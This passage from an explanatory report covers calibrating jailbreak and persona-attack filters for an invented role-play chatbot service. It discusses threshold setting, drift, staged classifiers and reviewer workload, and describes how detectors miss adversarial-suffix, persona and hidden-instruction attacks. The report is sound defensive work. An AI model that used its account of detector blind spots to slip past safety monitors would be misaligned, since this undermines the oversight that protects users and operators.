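In a sample of 10,000 legitimate conversations, 100 score above a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, and only 10 score above one set for 0.1%. The stricter threshold therefore depends on ten unusual conversations, and another sample would contain a different ten. According to *FARE* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, if the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *m* scores, the true false-positive rate exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *m* + 1 − *r*. With 10,000 items and the tenth-highest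 score, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.048% and 0.171%. An operator of the invented service who aimed for 0.1%, or 999 false alarms a day, could get anywhere from about 480 to 1,710.

Berlin offers a rule for planning the sample. To get within a fraction *e* of a target rate *p*, with about 95% confidence, the operator needs

*n* ≈ 4 / (*e*²*p*)

legitimate items. Getting within a quarter of a 1% target takes 6,400 conversations, and getting within a quarter of a 0.1% target takes 64,000.

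A threshold set this way exceeds the budget about half the time, so an operator that has promised users a maximum rate needs a stricter one. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, sets thresholds for factory inspection so that the true false-alarm rate stays within the target with 95% confidence. For a 0.1% budget and 10,000 conversations, the same calculation puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The smallest sample that allows this follows the rule of three given earlier, and is 299 items for a 1% target, according to Deng. With so few items, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, so a single odd story could determine how many attacks the filter misses.

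Attacks left in the calibration data push the threshold too high. A random sample of 10,000 of the invented service's conversations contains about 10 attacks. An operator aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1% would set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If nine of the attacks outscore every legitimate conversation, that score belongs to the highest-scoring legitimate one. The actual false-positive rate would then be about 0.01%, and the filter would miss attacks it could have caught. To prevent this, reviewers can read the few dozen highest-scoring conversations and remove the attacks before the operator sets the threshold.

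### Thresholds set on the wrong conversations

A larger sample reduces chance error, but not the error from sampling the wrong kind of conversation. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless. GradSafe compares gradients (the changes a prompt would make to the model's parameters in training), HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusal, and the fourth detector is a simple probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. For comparison, they also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They ran all five with four older open models and twelve families of attack.

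They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. MTK's false-positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The small calibration sample explains little of this, because chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%, and thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%.

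This is partly because MTK and the probe used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so new Dolly prompts got unusually low scores. But the perplexity filter, which has no reference prompts, also exceeded the budget with every model. Real users also write differently from the people who compile instruction collections.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced detection. With Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its earlier detection rate had depended on allowing false positives at nearly five times the allowed level.

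| MTK, by chatbot model | False positives on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% budget | Attacks caught, 1% budget | In-the-wild jailbreaks caught, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 93.8% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 93.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 72.5% |

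The last four columns use thresholds set on ToxicChat, except for AUROC, which needs no threshold. Among detectors that read model internals, the simple probe with Llama 3 caught the most attacks at the 1% budget, averaging 41.6%. MTK with Llama 3 had the highest AUROC of all, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks at that budget.

A small error in the threshold can also make a filter miss most attacks of one type. Some attacks, for example, add a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

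The family closest to persona jailbreaks consists of prompts that people wrote and used in the wild. MTK caught 75 of 80 with both Llama 3 and Mistral, but with so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 86% to 98%. Tehabsim and colleagues give separate results for this family only for MTK and only at the 5% budget. That budget would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day on the invented service. The attackers in these tests also did not try to evade the detectors.

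### What this implies for a companion app

None of these tests used a companion app, so what follows is an inference from the spectrum effect described earlier. Suppose a vendor sets a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on traffic that is 2% role-play, and the filter is 25 times as likely to flag legitimate role-play as other legitimate conversations, roughly the ratio assumed earlier for the invented filter. The false-positive rate is then about 0.7% for ordinary conversations and 17% for role-play. On an app where 90% of legitimate conversations are role-play, the filter would flag about 15% of all legitimate conversations, even though it met the vendor's 1% target on the original traffic.

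The closest direct evidence comes from *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), which tests three prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on a public set of harmless prompts, then applied it to 398 harmless prompts from a collection of role-play and jailbreak prompts. The two versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 16.6% and 19.6% of them. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 1.3%, so the problem varies a lot between filters.

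In Liu's comparison of injection detectors for AI agents, the same ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other. By analogy, a new companion app with no traffic would do better to borrow calibration data from another role-play service than from a general assistant. It should replace the borrowed data with its own conversations as soon as it has enough, and expect the correct threshold to catch fewer attacks than the vendor advertised.

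### How attacks, users and models change

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They reconstructed most of the jailbreak traffic from votes on a website where people shared such prompts, assuming that users would choose prompts that were popular or rising fast. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

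They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. Over the whole period it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the detector they never retrained. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better. But when the detector began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, it could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and monthly retraining gave almost no benefit.

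Self-training may work much less well when attacks are rare. Jailbreaks made up about a sixth of the study's data, so a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would mislabel about 20 harmless prompts as attacks and correctly label nearly 3,900 jailbreaks. On the invented service, the same detector would produce about 1,000 false attack labels and 1,000 true ones every day. If the false labels were mostly dark stories, each round of retraining would teach the filter to flag more of them. Piet and colleagues left out harmless prompts from forums devoted largely to role-play and world-building, so their study can't show whether this would happen.

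Weekly retraining also fails when an attack is unlike any earlier one. On two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful replies. The test described earlier, which inserts known harmful requests into a suspicious wrapper, caught 51% and 79%. This test is too slow to run on every conversation, but it can find new attacks for reviewers to examine.

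*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct warning. Its test compares the model's activations on each recent attack with those on every known type of attack, and measures how unusual the attack would be for each type. It averages this evidence over the last ten attacks and raises an alarm if even the best-matching type fits poorly three times in a row. The test detected 45.8% of new types, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. It assumes that every input is an attack, so an operator would have to run it only on attacks that reviewers have confirmed. Attacks that the filter misses would be included only if audits of unflagged conversations found them.

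Updating a filter to catch a new attack can weaken it against older ones. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples resembling a family of attacks that add a string of characters, then reset the threshold. With Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection fell even for the targeted family, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%.

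Legitimate use changes as well. If a new role-playing game doubled the invented service's legitimate role-play, and the filter still flagged 7.4% of it, false alarms would rise from 9,990 to about 17,300 a day. The overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.6% even though the filter hadn't changed, and the extra flags could easily look like a wave of attacks. Seasonal events may have a milder effect. In a simulated company studied in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised false security alarms from 30 to 35 a day.

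Updating the filter or the chatbot can invalidate a threshold. Retraining a filter changes its scores, so a conversation that scored 0.8 last week may score 0.6 this week. Berlin's remedy is to use legitimate traffic to convert each new version's raw scores to a fixed scale, so that 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Even if the operator leaves the filter alone, updating the chatbot changes the activations that a probe reads and the replies that an exchange classifier reads.

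### When a low score stops meaning safe

Biswas's study shows how badly detectors' scores can mislead after attacks change. With the thresholds fixed as before, Biswas tested the detectors on several kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in emails and tables. They missed 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the kind. They did best on jailbreak prompts, which resembled their training data, and missed 1% to 14% of those.

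The missed attacks' average scores ranged from about 0.001 to 0.007. Any missed attack had to score near zero because the thresholds themselves were between 0.004 and 0.028, but most scored well below even those. An operator that read only the conversations just below the threshold might therefore find few of them.

A standard calibration check can miss this failure. It measures the gap between a filter's scores and the actual share of attacks, averaged over all items, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on scams and misinformation hidden in documents, the average gap was 0.062, which looks good, but on the attacks alone it was 0.907. The test had 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks, so correct low scores for the harmless documents dominated the average. The check is even less informative when attacks are rarer. On the invented service, a filter that gave every conversation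 a score of zero would have an average gap of only 0.001.

Resetting the threshold fixes some of these failures but not others. Biswas also used a general-purpose language model as a judge. On hidden instructions that changed the model's task, the judge still ranked attacks well above harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, but missed 80.5% of the attacks at the old threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so the operator could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks within the 1% false-alarm budget. The ProtectAI detector gave many harmless documents such high scores that a threshold meeting the budget missed 99% of the same attacks. An operator with such a filter has to retrain or replace it.

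### A schedule of checks

The intervals below are a matter of judgement and suit a service about as large as the invented one.

| When | What to check | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Flags and appeals, by type of use | The number moves well outside its normal range for that day of the week |
| Weekly | A random sample of flags from each type of use | The false-positive rate for any type is clearly above its budget |
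| Monthly | A sampled audit that includes unflagged conversations with very low scores | Reviewers find missed attacks, especially several of the same kind |
| Quarterly | Fresh calibration data and the full test set | The new threshold differs from the old one by more than sampling error |
| Before any change to the filter, the chatbot or the product | Recent legitimate conversations, scored with the new version | Always refit the threshold |

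The weekly check requires reading only a few hundred conversations, because the operator already knows how many role-play conversations the filter flagged and reviewers only have to estimate what share of those flags are wrong. The hypothetical filter flags about 8,190 role-play conversations a day. If reviewers read 400 of them and find 356 false alarms, the estimate is 7,290 false alarms among 99,000 legitimate role-plays, or 7.4%, with a margin of about a quarter of a percentage point. With separate figures for companion chats, games, dark fiction and sexual fiction, the operator would see problems that are not visible in the overall rate.

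Appeals arrive faster than the weekly sample but are less representative. If 1% of the people affected by the invented filter's false alarms appealed, the operator would receive about 100 appeals a day, and a doubling would be obvious within a day. But many people never appeal, and some appeals will come from attackers, so the operator should use appeals to spot sudden changes and new kinds of mistake, and the weekly sample to estimate the false-positive rate.

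The checks also produce false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran common tests for changes in data on 30 days of traffic that hadn't changed. The population stability index, a widely used measure, raised an alarm on all 30 days when the sample was 50 items a day, but on fewer than two when it was 200. An operator that tests five types of use every week makes 260 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% significance level about 13 would signal a change by chance. Rechecking each alarm on a second sample before resetting anything would cut that to fewer than one.

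If software adjusted the threshold every day so that the filter always flagged the same share of traffic, the reviewers' workload would stay steady, but the filter would miss a larger share of attacks when a new jailbreak spread. If attacks on the invented service rose from 1,000 to 10,000 a day and the filter could still flag only 10,890 conversations, the software would raise the threshold to keep the number of flags the same, and a larger share of the attacks would score below it.

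## Adding a second check and milder responses

Moving a threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. A second check can remove false alarms while missing fewer additional attacks than raising the threshold would, because it examines only the flagged conversations and can examine them more closely. Doctors have long done something similar, screening many people with a sensitive test, which misses few cases, and then giving those who test positive a more specific test before treating anyone.

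Breast screening has several such steps. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from a German study of 463,094 women. Without AI support, radiologists recalled 38.3 of every 1,000 women they screened, and 14.9% of the recalled women had cancer. Clinics normally take more images of recalled women and do a biopsy only if something still looks suspicious. Biopsies found cancer 59.2% of the time, so the odds of cancer were about eight times as high among women who had a biopsy as among all recalled women.

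A second look at the same image achieves much less. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, an AI system scored 2,257 mammography examinations that had already led to a recall. At a very low cutoff, it would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%. The share of recalls that were correct would have risen only from 12.8% to 16.5%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the idea that new evidence helps more than rereading the same evidence.

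### Two checks on the invented service

Suppose the invented service replaces its single filter with two checks. The first catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of legitimate conversations. The second examines only the flagged conversations and keeps the flag on 95% of the attacks and 2% of the false alarms. The last row of the table shows the results if the second check keeps the flag on 40% of the false alarms instead.

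| Invented service, one day | Attacks | Legitimate conversations | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both, second check keeps 2% of false alarms | about 903 | 999 | 47.5% |
| Flagged by both, second check keeps 40% of false alarms | about 903 | 19,980 | 4.3% |

If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, their rates multiply, so the combined detection rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. The pair then catches about as many attacks as the original filter and raises a tenth as many false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), which is about AI tools that look for security flaws, does the same calculation with weaker checks and a prevalence of 5%. In that example, a second check raises precision from 14% to 57%.

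In the bad case, the pair raises twice as many false alarms as the original filter. Yet the second check could have the same advertised error rate in both cases. Suppose it would wrongly flag 2% of all legitimate conversations, or 19,980 a day. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, only 999 of them fall among the conversations that the first check wrongly flagged. If both checks react to the same persona wording, all 19,980 may fall there, or 40% of the first check's false alarms.

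Even much weaker overlap between the two checks' mistakes lowers precision. *Agentic Security* models a second check that sometimes repeats the first one's mistakes and is otherwise independent. On the invented service, if the second check repeated one in ten of the first check's mistakes, precision would fall from 47.5% to 13.3%.

There is some evidence that AI judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheap judge that passes its less confident verdicts to a more expensive one. The cheap judge's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy on most tests. But the expensive judge repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the mistakes the cheap judge made most confidently, against a baseline of 33.6% to 63.7%, so it could seldom have corrected the wrong verdicts that the cheap judge kept. These judges were grading work against a rubric, so the result applies to persona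 filters only by analogy.

The second check should therefore use different evidence. *Agentic Security* recommends a model from another company, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first check can't be fooled on. It treats two prompts to the same model as one slower detector. For a persona filter, the obvious new evidence is the reply. A second check of the prompt and reply together can ignore the character and look for a method that would work.

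Before launch, an operator can test whether the two checks make the same mistakes by running the second on 400 confirmed false alarms from the first. The second check should flag about 8 of them if the mistakes are unrelated and about 160 in the bad case, where the mistakes often overlap, so even this small sample would show the difference. A random sample of legitimate conversations wouldn't show it, because the second check would flag 2% of them either way.

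Cost is another reason to run the checks in sequence. Waibl and colleagues found that detecting jailbreaks with the leading commercial models costs 10 to 100 times as much as with dedicated detectors. If the invented service ran an expensive judge second, the judge would check 50,900 conversations a day instead of a million. The users in those conversations may have to wait, though. In the simulated company from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, one language model took 0.9 seconds per alert and another took 6.1.

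Even a perfect second check can't catch the 50 attacks a day that the first one misses, because it runs only on messages the first one flags. The first threshold should therefore be loose, which is acceptable only because a first flag leads to another check and not to a refusal.

### Staged classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for staged filters in use. Those figures concern weapons, so they apply to persona filters only by analogy.

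The company's first published version had no stages of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies, using synthetic examples written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covering the same subjects had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreaks, required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

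Researchers at the company then looked for a first stage that needed less computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried probes that read the model's own activations and passed suspicious prompts about biological weapons to a large classifier. The best first stages cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The total computation is the first stage's plus the second stage's multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. A classifier that would add 25% to the invented service's computation if it read every conversation adds about 1.3% if it reads only the 5.1% that the first check flags. A probe adds a further 0.1%, using the study's illustrative figure.

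At some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes, so the probe cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. The tests used collected prompts, many of them synthetic, rather than a sample of real traffic.

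The 2026 successor, by Cunningham and colleagues, does have figures from real traffic. It again covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares four designs from that study.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier that reads everything | 150 | 0.038% |
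| Small classifier, then an exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier whose score is combined with the probe's | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Running the classifiers in stages mainly saved computation. The refusal rate roughly halved when the exchange classifier replaced the separate classifiers, but barely changed when a small classifier was added in front of it. Part of the saving came from better models, since a newer second-stage classifier alone cut computation by a factor of three.

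Anthropic reports that the final design cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% with the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers to 0.05%, with about 1% extra computation. Compared with the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the 2026 study, the drop is about a third.

The final design ran on real traffic for a month without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, close to the 5% in the invented example, and the second stage cleared about 99% of that. Even if all the remaining flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, below the 0.09% at which half of the invented service's flags would be right. Two stages can therefore reach a rate this low, at least for a subject that few people raise. This is harder for a persona filter, because role-players use the suspicious form every day.

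The evidence that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely related to the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were to each other, but they measured this on attempted attacks. The result suggests that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they raise different false alarms. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

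Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested another arrangement for requests about cyberattacks. A probe decided the clear cases, whether harmless or harmful, and only the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, went to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the language model for every prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

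Their results also show that an expensive judge doesn't always raise fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, and the selected probe flagged 0.7%. On harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks, Flash flagged 14.1% and the probe 6.7%. Kramár and colleagues could accept the higher rates on these lookalikes because, when setting thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as serious as one on a lookalike. The operator of a role-play service would want very different weights, because its best customers write prompts that resemble attacks.

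### Directing reviewers' effort

People can also provide the second check, if the operator doesn't ask them to read too much. A Swedish breast-screening trial tested AI as a way to direct radiologists' effort. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

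Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, a figure from earlier results of the trial. This is consistent with about 90% of mammograms in the AI group going to a single reader, which makes roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

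The trial tested the risk scores and the markings together, so we can't tell which of them raised detection. A radiologist also still read every mammogram. A chat service that lets 95% of conversations through based on one automatic score relies far more on that score than the Swedish clinics did on theirs.

Axelsson warned that security officers stop checking alarms when most are false, a problem now called alert fatigue. In the invented service, a reviewer who cleared all 10,890 of the original filter's daily flags without reading any would be right 91.7% of the time, so an operator that judged reviewers by their accuracy might not notice.

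Rarity causes a separate problem, even for reviewers who are trying hard. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. This happens, for example, when people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons.

A good automatic second check helps with both problems. If reviewers read everything flagged by the hypothetical first check, they would find one attack in every 54 conversations and, at two minutes each, need about 1,700 hours a day. After the second check, nearly half of the remaining conversations are attacks, and reading them takes about 63 hours a day. The simulated company in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* narrows its alarms even further. Its 422,509 daily events produce 4,732 warning signals, which software combines into 85 alerts for a language model to judge. Analysts receive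 42 to 47 alerts a day, including 21 urgent signals that skip the model, and two or three of these alerts are false.

This doesn't help with audits of unflagged conversations. On the invented service, only about one in 10,000 of these conversations is an attack, so reviewers will probably overlook some of the few they come across. The operator can measure the share they miss by mixing in known attacks. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted attacks, they are missing about 30%, and the operator should divide the number of real attacks they find by 0.7. The planted attacks have to resemble the ones the filter misses, because famous jailbreak prompts would be too easy to spot and the operator would underestimate how many real attacks the reviewers overlook.

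### Waiting for repeated flags

An operator can also wait to act until the same user has set off the filter several times. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses the term "m-strike" policies for rules that require a fixed number of alarms before the operator acts.

Repeated flags would be very strong evidence if the filter's errors were independent. Suppose that 0.1% of the invented service's users are attackers, and that the original filter is 90 times as likely to flag an attacker's conversation as a legitimate user's. After one flag, the probability that the user is an attacker is 8.3%. A second independent flag would multiply the odds by 90 again and raise the probability to 89%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%.

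That calculation assumes that flags are independent, but the filter's mistakes tend to fall on the same people, as they do with long conversations. Suppose a service suspends anyone with three flags in 20 conversations, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate conversations. If the mistakes were independent, the rule would suspend about one legitimate user in 1,000. Suppose instead that one legitimate user in 30 writes the kind of story that the filter flags 30% of the time, and that the filter never flags anyone else's legitimate conversations. The overall false alarm rate is still 1%, but the rule would suspend 96% of those writers, or about one legitimate user in 31.

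The people most at risk are role-players who return to the same character every evening. They may be flagged a third time only because the character hasn't changed. A fairer rule would count only flags that come from separate stories and have been confirmed by a check of the reply. A reviewer who clears a story could also stop its later flags from counting, as long as someone looks again if the requests change. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless story cleared and then use it for something harmful.

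Waiting suits decisions about accounts, but the operator still needs some response to each dangerous reply.

### Matching the response to the evidence

With several checks, the response to a flag can vary. The responses in the table are judgement calls.

| Evidence | Share that are attacks, invented service | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The first check flags the prompt | 1.9% | Run the second check, with no notice to the user |
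| The second check flags the reply | 47.5% | Replace the dangerous passage and tell the user |
| A reviewer confirms an attack | Depends on the reviewer's accuracy | Refuse further requests of that kind and warn the user |
| Reviewers confirm attacks in several separate stories | Higher still | Suspend the account, with a right of appeal |

When about half of the flags are wrong, the response users see should be acceptable to a novelist with a legitimate request. The operator could have the model rewrite the scene without the working poison recipe while keeping the poisoner's voice. Another option is to fall back to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for some biology requests to Claude Fable 5, if that model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Either response would affect about 1,000 legitimate conversations a day, compared with 9,990 under the original filter.

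Some harms are too serious for the response to depend on a second check. On the invented service, the second check clears about 49,000 false alarms a day but also lets through about 48 real attacks, or one for roughly every 1,030 false alarms cleared. If catching one attack matters more than avoiding that many false alarms, as it may for requests about weapons, the operator should respond as soon as the first check flags the prompt.
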